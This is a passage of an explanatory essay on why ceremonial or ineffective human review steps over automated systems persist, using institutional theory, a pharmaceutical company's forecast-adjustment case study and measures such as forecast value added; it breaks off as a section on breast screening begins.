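# Why Ineffective Review Steps Persist in Organizations That Oversee Automated Systems

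## What a review step is, and when it is only ceremonial

A review step is a point in a process where a person or a system checks an output and can change or stop it. For example, a radiologist on a night shift in an emergency department performs one each time she checks a head scan that software has already searched for bleeding. The software has outlined a suspect region and given a probability of haemorrhage. She looks at both, agrees and signs. By morning she has signed sixty scans without changing any of the software's findings. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) constructs a scenario much like this one to illustrate how people oversee an AI tool. The hospital in that scenario has further review steps, in which a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses and a clinical safety officer watches for drift in the software's performance.

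Organizations place checks of this sort on credit decisions, sales forecasts, machine-written code and the release of new AI models. They also use software to check people's work. Some of these checks improve results, but others continue for years after evidence has shown that they add little. The reasons have at least as much to do with how organizations work as with the people who do the checking.

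Nobody can tell from sixty signatures whether the radiologist's check protects patients. That requires comparing how patients fare with the check to how they would fare if the software's reading went straight to the treating doctor. A working review makes outcomes better than they would be without it. A ceremonial review is one that people perform and record but that has almost no effect on what happens next. A review can also change a good deal without improving anything. When staff adjust a system's sales forecast, for instance, the new number may be no closer to actual sales than the original. Such a review is just as ineffective as a ceremonial one, though it is not ceremonial in the strict sense.

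A reviewer's override rate is the share of cases in which the reviewer changes or rejects the output under review. The radiologist's was zero that night. The catch rate is the share of real errors that the reviewer detects. Nobody knows the radiologist's catch rate, because calculating it would require knowing which of the sixty readings were wrong. Any software that logs changes can produce the override rate with almost no extra work, which is one reason people rely on it more than they should.

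### What the reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information, competence, time and the authority to change the result. The radiologist has to see the scan and the patient's history, not just the software's outline. She has to be able to read a head scan unaided, and to keep that skill after years of using the software. She needs more than a few seconds per scan, and the power to overrule the software without, for example, waiting an hour for a supervisor's countersignature. The check fails if any one of these is missing. Even an expert will approve whatever she is given if she has no time, and so will someone with plenty of time who can't recognise a haemorrhage.

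Gaube and colleagues similarly argue that intervention requires both the understanding to recognise that something is wrong and the control to do something about it. They warn of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to prevent it. They also judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is the same standard as the counterfactual comparison.

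*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for applications built on large language models. It found that the literature repeatedly invokes human oversight without stating which human reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule.

Two terms in use in 2026 describe the result. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use "fictional human oversight" for an arrangement that looks supervised although the reviewer has no practical capacity for independent judgment. Their list of what reviewers may lack matches the four needs above and adds incentives. The article is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how common the problem is. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, adapt their title from "greenwashing", the practice of making a product sound kinder to the environment than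 it is. Humanwashing means using phrases such as "human in the loop" to present a system as favorably as possible while keeping quiet about its drawbacks. They advise anyone who meets the phrase to ask what effect the human has on the decisions and whether any work demonstrates it. If the human has no evident effect, they consider humanwashing likely.

Neither term means quite the same as ceremonial review. Kasneci and Kasneci describe the reviewer's situation, and Wilson and colleagues describe how people talk about it, but whether a review is ceremonial depends on its effect on results. Even a reviewer with every advantage can approve everything out of habit.

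### Where the idea of ceremonial procedure comes from

Decades before the present worry about AI, researchers observed that organizations keep procedures for reasons other than results. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why modern organizations have so much formal structure (offices, programmes, written procedures) when research kept finding that it was only loosely connected to daily work. They argued that societies hold settled beliefs about what a proper organization contains, backed by law, public opinion and professional training. They call these beliefs myths because people take them for granted whatever their effect on the work. An organization that adopts the expected structures gains legitimacy, which brings resources and a better chance of survival. In one of their examples, a sick worker must see a doctor who follows accepted procedure, and whether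 the treatment helps is less important.

The expected structures often get in the way of the work, though. Organizations cope by decoupling, which means letting what people do differ from the formal structure. Staff solve practical problems informally while the structure stays intact on paper. Inspection could expose the difference, so organizations inspect as little as they can and make any remaining inspection ceremonial. Meyer and Rowan describe hospitals that try to ignore information on cure rates and schools that play down measures of achievement.

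The article is theoretical. It offers propositions with illustrations and does not measure how often this happens. It predicts that ceremony should be common wherever outsiders find the output hard to judge. Customers and governments can inspect and condemn a car more easily than a high-school graduate, for example. Checks on automated systems vary in the same way, since a sales forecast can be compared with actual sales within months, while a wrongly refused loan may never be discovered.

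The accounting scholar Michael Power, in *The Audit Society* (1997), found this kind of ceremony in auditing itself. From the early 1980s, auditing in the United Kingdom and North America spread far beyond company accounts, to medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. It kept growing even though critics inside and outside universities complained that it displaced the goals it was supposed to serve. Power returned to the question of why it kept growing in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019). He accepts Meyer and Rowan's explanation of why organizations adopt doubtful practices, but thinks it explains too little about how those practices then last and multiply.

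Power's own explanation centres on the audit trail, the process of turning an organization's activity into accounts that someone can later trace and check. Organizations reshape themselves to be auditable. The staff who produce the trail every day come to treat the account as the facts of performance, even when they know how much it leaves out, and they carry the habit into areas where no rule requires it. In the hospital, "100% of scans reviewed" would be such an account. After enough monthly reports, staff could easily forget that the figure counts signatures. Power's model is also theoretical, but unlike the older account, it explains how a check can become established among people who know its limits.

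### A rule that nobody follows, and a rule that does not help

Meyer and Rowan wrote mainly about the gap between what the rules require and what people do. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this policy–practice decoupling. They argue that it has obscured a more prevalent and more consequential gap, means–ends decoupling, in which people follow the rule but doing so fails to achieve its purpose. A hospital that requires a radiologist to read every scan, but has nobody reading them at three in the morning, is an example of policy–practice decoupling. The decoupling is means–ends if she reads every scan but misses the same bleeds that the software misses, because the hospital has then complied in full without making its patients safer.

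Whether an ineffective check counts as a gap between policy and practice or between means and ends can depend on how the rule is worded. A radiologist who approves a report with a two-second click complies with a rule that she must sign each report, but breaks a rule that she must read each scan independently. Ineffective checks on automated systems are mostly means–ends cases, in which people follow the rule but it doesn't achieve its purpose, if only because designers can build the workflow so that no output leaves it without a time-stamped approval.

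*How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from outside computing. Nestlé acted on its child labour policy, making a substantial effort to monitor and remedy child labour in its supply chain, including through local training. Many years later, the system had still not substantially reduced child labour on cocoa farms.

Outside monitoring can make a company follow its policy, but Bromley and Powell think it is much less able to make the policy achieve anything. Where the link between means and ends is unclear, they expect monitoring and evaluation to make internal structures more complex, keep the organization in perpetual reform and draw resources away from its core goals. For example, a hospital that cannot tell whether a check works may well add another.

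Athanasopoulou and colleagues studied what narrows the gap. They compared the social and environmental programmes of four multinationals (two mining companies, a water utility and a tobacco company), using 81 interviews and 70 documents. All four companies named regulation as their strongest outside pressure, so differences in pressure are unlikely to explain why two came much closer to their goals. Those two found out what was happening at each site and changed their practices to suit. The other two collected information to standardize practice across the company. Because the study covers only four companies and relies on managers' and intended beneficiaries' perceptions of success, its findings are only suggestive. They fit the case of review, where an inspector can confirm in an afternoon that the radiologist signed sixty reports, but would have to learn a great deal about missed bleeds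 to confirm that the signing helped.

### Fraud and waste are different problems

Fraud requires someone who knowingly records a check that never took place, or knowingly presents a useless one as a safeguard. A ceremonial review does take place, and most of the people in it act in good faith. Meyer and Rowan say that the confidence ceremony generates is "in no way fraudulent", since the participants also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. *Symbolic pressures and the subtle dynamics of the institutional game*, an article in *The Academy of Management Perspectives*, argues that policymakers often promote a practice on the silent understanding that organizations will adopt it only for show, contrary to the usual assumption that policymakers mean what they say. In that case regulator and regulated deceive neither each other nor themselves, though they may deceive the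 public. The line between ceremony and fraud is not sharp, but a hospital that has measured its reviewers' catch rate, found it close to zero, and still tells patients that a doctor's check protects them is much closer to fraud than to ceremony.

A working review can still be wasteful. A review that catches two errors a year and occupies four full-time doctors is a working review because it improves outcomes, but the hospital might still be right to abolish it and let the doctors do more good elsewhere.

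### Three hard examples

A reviewer who approves everything may be checking a nearly perfect system. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software misreads 10 scans in every 10,000, and that a radiologist catches nine of those ten and never alters a correct reading. She then overrides 0.09% of the readings. Over 500 scans there is about a 64% chance that she changes nothing, in which case her log looks exactly like that of a colleague who signs without looking. Kasneci and Kasneci make the general point that when people approve most outputs unchanged, the reason may be a strong model or a ceremonial review, and that the two should not be conflated. Unlike her working review, the colleague's is ceremonial because he would approve the misread scans too. The hospital could detect the difference by planting known errors among the real cases. If the software never erred, even her review would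 add nothing.

A higher override rate would not settle whether the review is effective. If the same radiologist also wrongly changed 1% of the correct readings, then for every 10,000 scans she would remove nine errors and introduce about a hundred. Her override rate would rise to 1.1%, making her look more diligent, but her patients would be worse off. As evidence of this danger, Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses appeared in decision tasks and where the AI had outperformed the humans.

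Deterrence can make a working review look ceremonial. Suppose a committee must approve every new automated tool in a company and has not rejected one all year. The staff who bring proposals know that the committee will ask for test results, so they run the tests, find faults and fix them before the meeting. If the company abolished the committee, the testing would stop. The review works even though its override rate is zero, and anyone who looked only at the committee's decisions would wrongly call it ceremonial. Power's account of organizations that change themselves to be ready for audit describes the same mechanism. The critics he cites also describe its failure, when people learn to produce the right paperwork without changing the underlying work.

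Showing that an idle committee deters bad proposals requires evidence about the proposals themselves, such as those from before the committee existed or from a department without one. The lack of rejections, which the committee's defenders will naturally cite, is not enough. Also, only people can be deterred. Scanning software gives the same score whether or not a radiologist will check the result, and only the people who build, buy or configure the software can prepare more carefully because she will.

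In the last example, a scoring system refuses a woman housing benefit, and she asks for a person to hear her case. An official listens for twenty minutes, explains the decision and upholds it, as he almost always does. The hearing is ceremonial if it exists to correct errors and the system makes many that he misses, but it succeeds every time if it exists so that she can put her case to someone who is obliged to listen. The definition can cover this if outcomes include what people experience during the process as well as what they receive at the end. The same step can then be a working review for one purpose and ceremonial for another, so the agency should say which purpose it has in mind.

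The value of a hearing also depends on whether the official can change the decision. An official without that power can still offer an explanation and some sympathy, which a few applicants would want anyway. But most people who ask for a hearing presumably think it could change the outcome. If they would stop valuing it once they learned it couldn't, the agency is benefiting from their mistake.

### What ceremony is good for

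A review that catches nothing may still be worth having because it can give an organization legitimacy. Meyer and Rowan stress this benefit. They argue that an organization that rejects the expected ceremonies gives up an important source of support, and may then fail to document the efficiency it claims instead. A hospital that let software sign off on head scans alone might lose the confidence of patients and insurers even if its results were just as good.

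Ceremony also helps people work together. The treating doctor cannot re-read every scan before acting, but the radiologist's signature shows him that the reading is final and who made it. Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations operate day to day by assuming that everyone is doing their job properly, and that people committed to the formal structure tend to put real effort into fixing problems informally.

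Review also keeps people in practice. A junior doctor who reads sixty scans a night maintains her skill, at least if she forms her own view before looking at the software's outline, and the hospital will need that skill when the software fails. Kasneci and Kasneci list preserving expert review pathways among their safeguards against institutions losing the ability to correct errors.

The most important effect of a review step may be the record it leaves. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which acts on single outputs, from systemic oversight, which uses data gathered over days or weeks to retrain or redesign the system. A sign-off that changes nothing at the time can still supply part of the evidence for retraining the software months later. Power goes further and argues that accounts can give a value a solidity inside an organization that it would otherwise lack. In an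 example he takes from the accounting scholar Anthony Hopwood, health economists promoted the idea of the cost of patient care, but it became a fact that hospitals could act on only once accountants had a way to record it. Power therefore regards auditing as a trade-off between benefits and risks and does not call it inherently pathological.

The check is just as useful for training and record-keeping if everybody knows that it rarely catches an error, and the hospital could probably get much of both benefits by checking only a sample of the scans. But the check gives the hospital legitimacy largely because patients and regulators believe that it protects someone, so a hospital that depends on that legitimacy has a reason not to measure the catch rate.

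## Forecast review meetings at a pharmaceutical company

Managers at a pharmaceutical company in the UK spent years adjusting their software's sales forecasts without finding out whether the adjustments helped, although forecasts are easy to check against actual sales. The company had the software from about 1997 until 2015. *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2021) describes how the managers used it, how accurate the resulting forecasts were and why the practice lasted.

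The unnamed company is a subsidiary of an American group and sells medicines for people and animals. It watched its costs and prided itself on modern management. Before it had the software, staff often forecast sales by laying a ruler across a printed graph. The software cost about £30,000, according to *Understanding the use of forecasting software* (Goodwin, Lee and colleagues, 2006), an earlier account of the same company. A group of middle managers chose it over two alternatives by nine votes to one, mainly because it seemed easy to use. Vendors promoted such software largely on the accuracy of its statistical methods, but the marketing and sales staff particularly liked how easily they could change its forecasts.

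### How the researchers studied the company

The fieldwork began in 2004 and lasted about six months. Two or three researchers at a time visited the company's headquarters. They watched two of the meetings where managers settled the forecasts and interviewed seven people, including two logistics managers, a product manager, a finance manager and a student on a year's placement who forecast the steadier products. They taped the meetings and interviews, took separate notes and sent the company a summary to correct. They also attended two of the software vendor's user conferences and interviewed two of its developers. The company supplied more than 3,000 of its forecasts and the sales that followed, so the researchers could compare managers' beliefs about their corrections with the actual results.

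Fildes and Goodwin returned to the company 14 years after their first visits. They had not planned a long-term study, but hardly anyone had published research on the subject in the meantime. They found new software and a changed process, and interviewed people who had introduced the change or experienced it.

### How the company made a forecast

Three logistics managers forecast monthly demand for about 350 products two months ahead, because the factories needed that much notice. For each product, a manager first corrected the sales history for periods when stock had run out, so that it reflected what customers had wanted to buy. The software then fitted a trend to this history and extended it to produce the automatic forecast.

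The logistics managers often replaced the software's forecast by hand. They tried different lengths of sales history, usually two years but sometimes only six months, until the software produced a line that closely fitted recent sales. If the line still looked wrong, they dragged it with the mouse. They said that sales of a medicine follow a curve, rising as doctors take it up, levelling off, and falling once the patent expires and cheaper copies appear, whereas the software could draw only straight lines. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because a straight line is usually close enough to a slow curve over two months. Fildes and Goodwin suspect that the explanation was partly a pretext. One forecaster admitted to not knowing how the software calculated its figures.

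The redrawn line, called the baseline, then appeared on a large screen at one of 17 monthly review meetings, each covering a group of products. The product manager and the forecaster attended, with colleagues from market research, finance and the commercial side. The official purpose was to add market intelligence, meaning knowledge of coming events, such as the outcome of a tender, that past sales cannot reveal. Senior management required everyone present to agree on the final forecast and take joint responsibility for it. The meetings took about 80 person-hours a month. If five people attended each one and the meetings covered all 350 products, each product got an average of less than three minutes.

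The two meetings the researchers watched were very different. At the meeting on animal medicines, the product manager knew that two large customers were restocking their animals, which would raise demand for a particular drug in two months. The software lacked this kind of information, and nobody challenged him. At the other meeting, about a medicine for people, the group went over the last three months of the sales graph, trying to explain every rise and fall. When someone asked why November had been better than October, another person replied that November was always better, then remembered that it hadn't been the year before. Afterwards, the group replaced the baseline with its own figure, without working out how much any known event should change the baseline.

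Much of the movement in these graphs was probably unpredictable. Customers sometimes bought the company's products from its subsidiaries abroad, where prices were lower, and the managers learned only later how many sales they had lost that way.

After the meetings, the unit head received the forecasts by email, and in the third week of the month the board reviewed the major adjustments and agreed the figures. Senior management required written reasons for any change based on market intelligence, but not for redrawing the baseline. Goodwin and colleagues found some evidence that one product manager took advantage of this. He wanted his sales to beat the forecast, so he tried to have the baseline lowered during the redrawing, when the placement student was his forecaster, and then asked for few changes at the meeting. The board would have seen hardly any adjustments to question.

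### What the changes did to accuracy

Fildes and Goodwin mainly measure accuracy by the median absolute percentage error. For each forecast, they take the gap between the forecast and actual sales, ignore its direction, and express it as a percentage of actual sales:

absolute percentage error = 100 × |actual − forecast| ÷ actual

A forecast of 120 packs against sales of 100 has an error of 20%. The median is the middle value when the errors are sorted by size. Products that hardly sell can badly distort an average (a forecast of 50 packs against sales of 5 has an error of 900%), but they have little effect on the median.

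The drawback of the median is that it doesn't reflect how large the errors above it are, as *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts* (Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas, 2010) points out. Suppose five forecasts have errors of 2%, 6%, 14%, 30% and 200%. If a meeting reduces the 14% error to 10% but increases the 30% error to 90%, the median improves from 14% to 10% while the average worsens from about 50% to about 62%.

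The company had not kept the automatic forecasts, so to judge whether the managers' redrawing helped, the researchers simulated them. They ran another program with a similar algorithm on 24 months of past demand for the 136 products with enough data. The median error was 14.8% for the simulated forecasts and 14.5% for the managers' redrawn baselines, so redrawing reduced the median error by about 0.3 percentage points, if at all.

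Two years of data may have been too little to show how accurate the company's own software could be, in which case the redrawing did even less good than it seems. But if that software was less accurate than the researchers' substitute, the redrawing did more good than it seems. Goodwin and colleagues found that the managers made substantial changes, with the typical redrawn baseline differing from the simulated forecast by 10.5%. They also found that when redrawing did bring the baseline closer to actual demand, the final forecast after the meeting was no more accurate (the correlation was −0.006).

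The meetings did better. They changed 62.3% of the baselines, and the median error fell from 17.3% to 14.3%. The redrawn baseline has a median error of 14.5% in one comparison and 17.3% in the other, so the two evidently cover different sets of forecasts and their gains can't be added together. Only 51.3% of the meetings' changes brought the forecast closer to actual sales, barely better than chance. The median error could still fall by three points because the changes that helped tended to be larger. Among the smallest quarter of changes, 45% improved the forecast, compared with 58% among the largest quarter.

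Downward changes improved the forecast 59% of the time, while upward changes did so only 46% of the time. Fildes and Goodwin also calculate forecast value added, the percentage by which a human adjustment reduces the error of a system's forecast, using average rather than median errors. By this measure, the meetings reduced error by about 5% overall. Downward changes reduced it by about 20%, and upward changes increased it by about 11%. These figures slightly overstate the benefit of downward changes because they leave out nine cases in which managers cut a forecast to zero and customers then bought the product.

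In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, an article on this company and three others, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) attribute the poor upward changes to optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. They suspect that people made many of the small changes to show that they were doing their job. People tend to make large changes only when they have solid information, because senior managers may notice if one goes wrong.

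At the meeting on the human medicine, the managers weighed the embarrassment of forecasting too high against the danger of running out, and judged running out to be worse. That is a defensible position for a medicine, and it would justify some upward changes that look like errors in the statistics. But the managers themselves gave accuracy as the reason for their changes, and the company could have allowed for shortages openly at a later stage, when it compared stock levels with inventory targets. The 2007 article recommends forecasting the most likely demand first, then separately adjusting for the costs of having too much or too little.

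The review was therefore partly useful. The meetings changed 62.3% of baselines and, on the whole, made the forecasts somewhat better. But the redrawing took skilled people's time for almost no gain, and the small changes made at the meetings were also wasteful. Upward changes made the forecasts worse on average.

Banning upward changes would not have been sensible, though. The news about the restocked farms justified one, and it was the clearest market intelligence that the researchers report from either meeting. The company would probably have done better to keep the automatic forecast and discuss only products for which somebody had definite news of a large effect. That might have freed most of the 80 hours for other work.

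### Who gained from the process

Fildes and Goodwin argue that this process persisted because of what each group got out of it. They draw on actor-network theory, a school of sociology that treats anything that can prompt action, including an object, as an actor. Goodwin and colleagues give the example of a heavy hotel key, which is an actor because its weight gets guests to return it to reception. The explanation doesn't depend on whether objects have purposes of their own, which critics deny, because the important interests in this case belonged to people.

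The vendor wanted to sell one standard product to many companies, and a developer told the researchers that a customer who wanted a new feature would have to help pay for it. Making the forecasts easy to override was a cheap alternative, because customers could make up for the standard methods' shortcomings with their own labour. It also made customers less likely to blame the software for a bad forecast, because they had usually changed the forecast themselves. Satisfied customers kept paying for maintenance and upgrades and helped attract new customers.

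The logistics managers had to present their baselines to colleagues who expected an explanation for every bump in the graph, so they benefited from a line that passed close to recent sales, which made them look competent. The software also made their work look professional, and joint ownership meant that they were not solely responsible for large errors.

The product managers had the most to lose from a more automatic process. The meetings let them display their knowledge of their markets, and one told the researchers that there was "no way" the software could have that knowledge. He was right about events like the restocked farms, but the figures suggest that product managers also often intervened without such knowledge. The meetings also gave them influence over the forecasts, on which sales targets and therefore sales representatives' bonuses depended. A product manager wanted the forecast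 high enough to avoid running out of stock but low enough for his sales to beat it.

Senior managers, including the accountants, received forecasts on time from a system they believed was modern, and they had no evidence that it wasn't. They wanted all the relevant middle managers to take part, and showing the figures on a large screen, where anyone could see them being changed, suited this aim. The rule about written reasons gave them a sense of control. The accountants could also use the meetings to resist product managers who wanted more stock. The software cost little compared with the company's turnover, while replacing it would have been expensive and disruptive and would probably have caused a quarrel with the middle managers.

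The practice lasted without coordination because each group had its own reason to leave it alone. The software's main technical weakness also helped preserve it, since a program that drew only straight lines always gave managers a respectable reason to adjust its forecasts. The meetings also produced a single figure that marketing, finance and logistics had all accepted. This agreement probably had some value to the company even when the figure was no better than the automatic one, but reaching it did not require so many hours or so much redrawing.

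### Why the improvement project left the process alone

Three years before the fieldwork, the company had adopted Six Sigma, a data-driven method for eliminating defects in a process, and one of its projects under the method dealt with forecasting. Managers chose the subject because they were worried about accuracy and because, as one of them put it, forecasting took "an enormous amount of time, effort and resources and pain". They called it a big strategic project, and it was one reason they let the researchers in. Yet the researchers never heard anyone propose a different system or any other fundamental change.

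Part of the reason was that the company measured the error in its final forecasts but not how much each step contributed to it. Managers could see from the error that they had a problem, but not whether the software, the redrawing or the meeting was causing it. They could have found out only by comparing the forecasts before and after each step, and they had not kept the automatic forecasts.

The managers also misunderstood their own process. They called the final figures "System forecasts" and believed that they used the software fairly extensively, although its statistical methods had little influence on the result. Because they thought the software was already doing the forecasting, they looked for improvement in the information that people added to it. They wanted to make better use of what came up at the meetings, and one logistics manager regretted that they ignored the stock data they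 had for some customers. Their belief that nearly every movement in sales had a discoverable cause also encouraged this search for information, because it implied that a bad forecast meant somebody had failed to find the cause.

The people with the training to challenge the process were among those who ran it. Two of the three logistics managers had a Six Sigma "green belt", a qualification in applying statistics to management problems, but none had any training in statistical forecasting. They had received very little instruction in the software either, and the company had lost the manual long before. At the end of the interviews, one of the researchers suggested that the company might have the wrong software and needed a model that could follow a product's life cycle. The managers were sceptical, even though the suggestion was meant to address their own complaint about straight lines.

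### How the process ended

The group replaced the UK subsidiary's forecasting system for reasons that had little to do with the accuracy of the UK forecasts. Its regional subsidiaries all forecast in different ways, some with software and some by judgment alone, and managers outside the UK thought this inefficient. In 2011 the group set up a small central team to check and consolidate demand forecasts worldwide. The group had meanwhile adopted SAP business software for its other operations, and in 2013 it chose SAP's planning module for forecasting in every region. The UK subsidiary was satisfied with its old system, but this had little influence on the decision, and it gave the system up in 2015.

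In 2006, Goodwin and colleagues speculated that the process might change if new staff arrived and promoted company-wide business software, or if a Six Sigma campaign became influential. Company-wide software eventually brought the change.

The group considered a few alternatives to SAP but did not test which gave more accurate forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin note that the SAP module had a reputation for choosing poorly among statistical methods. A manager who led the change estimated that it had cut the average percentage error by around seven points, but he had no data to support this. The managers of the 1990s had also believed, without data, that their new software improved accuracy. There is no good evidence that the UK forecasts improved, though the group may well have gained from the change, since a common system also helped with logistics and manufacturing and let the regions share information.

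The new system stopped people from changing the settings behind the automatic forecast, and a forecaster who had worked with the old system missed its flexible graphs. The group thus eliminated much of the redrawing, the step with the least evident benefit, although nobody there had measured its value. People could still adjust the forecasts afterwards. The same manager estimated the share of human judgment at 30% for established products and 50% for new ones. The central team had gained the regions' support partly by meeting with local staff to agree on the final forecast, so the new process kept the part that the product managers valued most.

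### How far one company can be a guide

This evidence comes from a single company, where the researchers watched only two meetings. Goodwin and colleagues disclose that they began the study believing companies should leave regular patterns to statistical methods and adjust only for special events. They also acknowledge that managers may have behaved differently in front of forecasting experts. The placement student helped correct for this, because he had worked there for nine months but was still enough of an outsider to give a different view. The second visit took place after the change was complete, so the account of how it happened relies on the memories of a few people, some of whom had promoted it.

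The claim that the process lasted because it served the interests of those involved needs more caution than the accuracy figures. The researchers inferred those interests from interviews and observation, and it is easy to find some benefit for everyone in any lasting process and mistake it for the cause. In the claim's favour, Goodwin and colleagues published their analysis years before the process ended. They expected every group to resist a replacement and thought an outside push might be needed, and a decision from outside the subsidiary did end the process. This is only modest support, because it is a single correct expectation and the UK managers seem to have resisted little.

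The pattern of errors is common. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically helped for only just over half of products, and that upward adjustments were more likely to do harm. Staff interest in the forecasts may vary more from company to company. Sales and marketing staff at the pharmaceutical company cared a great deal about the forecasts, but sales staff at some of the other companies the researchers visited took little interest in them. A review there would have had fewer or different defenders.

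## Why nobody finds out whether the review works

The pharmaceutical company's managers knew how far off their final forecasts were, but not whether their meetings had made the error larger or smaller. Even a careful, honest organization can end up in this position, because ordinary experience doesn't provide the information it needs.

The value of a review is the difference between what happens when somebody checks the output and what would have happened if nobody had. In any single case, the organization sees only what happened with the check in place. Suppose its managers believe that the review helps when it does nothing. They will credit the review for good results, and they can explain bad ones by supposing that the reviewers caught many more errors than they missed. Both kinds of result fit the belief, so more experience alone can't correct it. The same is true of the mistaken belief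 that a good review is useless.

An organization can estimate a review's effect by comparing cases that went through it with cases that didn't. A bank might compare a branch that has the review with one that doesn't, or the year before the review began with the year after. The more the groups differ in other ways, the less reliable the estimate. A bank that introduced the review everywhere on the same day as the software being reviewed has no groups to compare.

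Reviews of forecasts are even easier to evaluate. A forecast of next month's sales has little effect on what customers buy, so anyone who kept the software's original figure can see how wrong it would have been by comparing it with actual sales at the end of the month, without running an experiment.

### How the evidence gets lost

The simplest obstacle is that organizations usually don't store the unreviewed output. When a manager drags a line on a screen or corrects a software-drafted letter, the new version usually replaces the old one. The organization needs only the final version to do its work, so it keeps the draft only if someone asks for it.

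In medicine, the equivalent of the draft is the opinion a doctor would have formed alone. Some researchers have tried to capture it by having radiologists record a reading of an image, then switch on the software's marks and record a second reading. This helps, but the radiologist knows that a second look is coming. If she searches less carefully the first time, the software will seem to have helped her find abnormalities that she would have found without it.

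Even complete records can't show whether a review works if the reviewer's decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome of a case, such as "repaid" or "defaulted", and the decision determines which cases receive one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lender's software approves 1,000 applications and a loan officer refuses 100 of them. Of the 900 people who get loans, 45 default, or 5%. If none of the 100 would have defaulted, the default rate without the officer would have been 4.5%, so the officer turned away 100 good customers and raised the rate slightly. If all 100 would have defaulted, the rate would have been 14.5%, and the officer prevented more than two thirds of the defaults.

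The lender's records fit both possibilities and everything in between. Even a million more applications in the same proportions would not narrow the range. To narrow it, the lender would have to grant some of the loans that the officer wants to refuse, and few managers would volunteer for that. The officer also finds out when a loan she let through defaults, but not when an applicant she refused would have repaid, so she hears only about the mistakes that encourage her to refuse more.

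Sales forecasts mostly avoid this problem because what customers buy usually doesn't depend on the forecast. When stock runs out, though, sales understate what customers wanted. It is also hard to tell whether adjusting forecasts helps, because people remember the successful adjustments and don't count the harmful ones. A manager who correctly raised a forecast because he knew about a tender can explain exactly what he did and why it worked. If he raises a forecast and sales fall short, he can blame a customer who delayed an order rather than the practice of adjusting.

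In their 2007 article on four companies, Fildes and Goodwin describe how easily forecasters found explanations for changes in sales. Forecasters would explain a jump in sales by saying that customers had stocked up before a price increase. If customers had not done so before the previous year's increase, the forecasters would say that interest rates had been high then. Fildes and Goodwin connect this with what psychologists call the illusion of control: people who put skill and effort into an activity tend to believe they have more control over the result than they do. Adjusting a forecast feels skilful, so forecasters come to believe they can predict random movements, which encourages them to adjust more. Forecasters in one of the companies never used sales data more than three years old because, they said, the trends had been different then. Fildes and Goodwin found no sign that anyone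 had tested this.

### Measuring what people add to a forecast

Forecast value added makes the missing comparison for forecasts:

forecast value added = 1 − (error of the final forecast ÷ error of the system's forecast)

It is 100% if the final forecast is perfect, zero if it is as wrong as the system's, and negative, with no lower limit, if people have made the forecast worse. In the invented example below, a manager raises the forecast for product A because he knows that a hospital is about to place a large order, and for product B because a colleague in sales is enthusiastic about it. Figures other than the percentages are packs sold in a month.

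| Product | System's forecast | Final forecast | Actual sales | System's error | Final error | Forecast value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 140 | 150 | 50 | 10 | 80% |
| B | 200 | 230 | 190 | 10 | 40 | −300% |
| Average of both | | | | 30 | 25 | 17% |

Together, the adjustments reduce the average error from 30 packs to 25, so the manager's work has some value. But if he had adjusted only product A, both final errors would have been 10 packs and forecast value added would have been 67%. The company has a reason to keep him involved based on the combined figure, but it needs the separate figures to see which of his habits to stop. A company that had not kept the system's forecasts would know only that its final forecasts were off by 25 packs on average.

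Averaging the two percentages for A and B gives −110%, which is misleading. B's percentage is so extreme only because the system's forecast for it was nearly right. The errors have to be averaged before the percentage is calculated. The result also depends on the error measure. The same two adjustments score 28% instead of 17% when errors are expressed as percentages of actual sales.

Companies can apply the measure to each step separately. *Overview of Forecast Value Added* (2024), in the practitioners' journal *Foresight*, describes the aim as eliminating waste by evaluating every point where people work on the forecast, including contributions from sales, marketing and finance.

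Researchers who made the comparison for companies found mixed results. For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts from the pharmaceutical company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. On average, adjustments improved accuracy at every company except the retailer, though small adjustments often reduced it. The 2007 article puts the average gain at the three companies at 3.6 percentage points, which is modest for the work involved. The food company's staff changed 91% of their expensive software's forecasts. The retailer's four forecasters changed only about 8%, but with more than 26,000 forecasts a week, they still made about 2,000 changes weekly.

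At the three companies other than the retailer, more than a third of the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction. As with product B, sales were lower than the system's original forecast. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that eliminating half of these wrong-direction adjustments would have improved accuracy by seven points, about twice as much as all the adjustments together did.

In the larger 2025 analysis by Fildes and colleagues, the share of products that adjustments helped was typically just over half, though it varied between data sets. A more damaging finding was that there was only weak evidence that forecasters made effective use of market intelligence, which is the usual reason for having people adjust forecasts. They seemed instead to respond to cues that were irrelevant or less informative. Companies willing to share their data with researchers may not be typical, but there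 is no obvious reason to think they forecast worse than others. A success rate just over half also makes it easy to remember selectively, because a forecaster will have plenty of real successes to recall.

It is harder to say how many companies check for themselves. Fildes and Goodwin also surveyed 149 forecasters, mostly in the United States, and 69% claimed their companies recorded the reasons for adjustments. Recording reasons is easier than measuring whether the adjustments helped, yet none of the four companies the researchers observed did it effectively. The survey covered other companies, so both results could be accurate, but the observations suggest that the 69% is too high.

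### A check that outlasted its evaluations

If ineffective reviews persist because nobody has measured them, they should end once someone does. Breast screening in the United States is a test of this, because researchers measured a review step repeatedly, on a very large scale, and published the results in leading journals.

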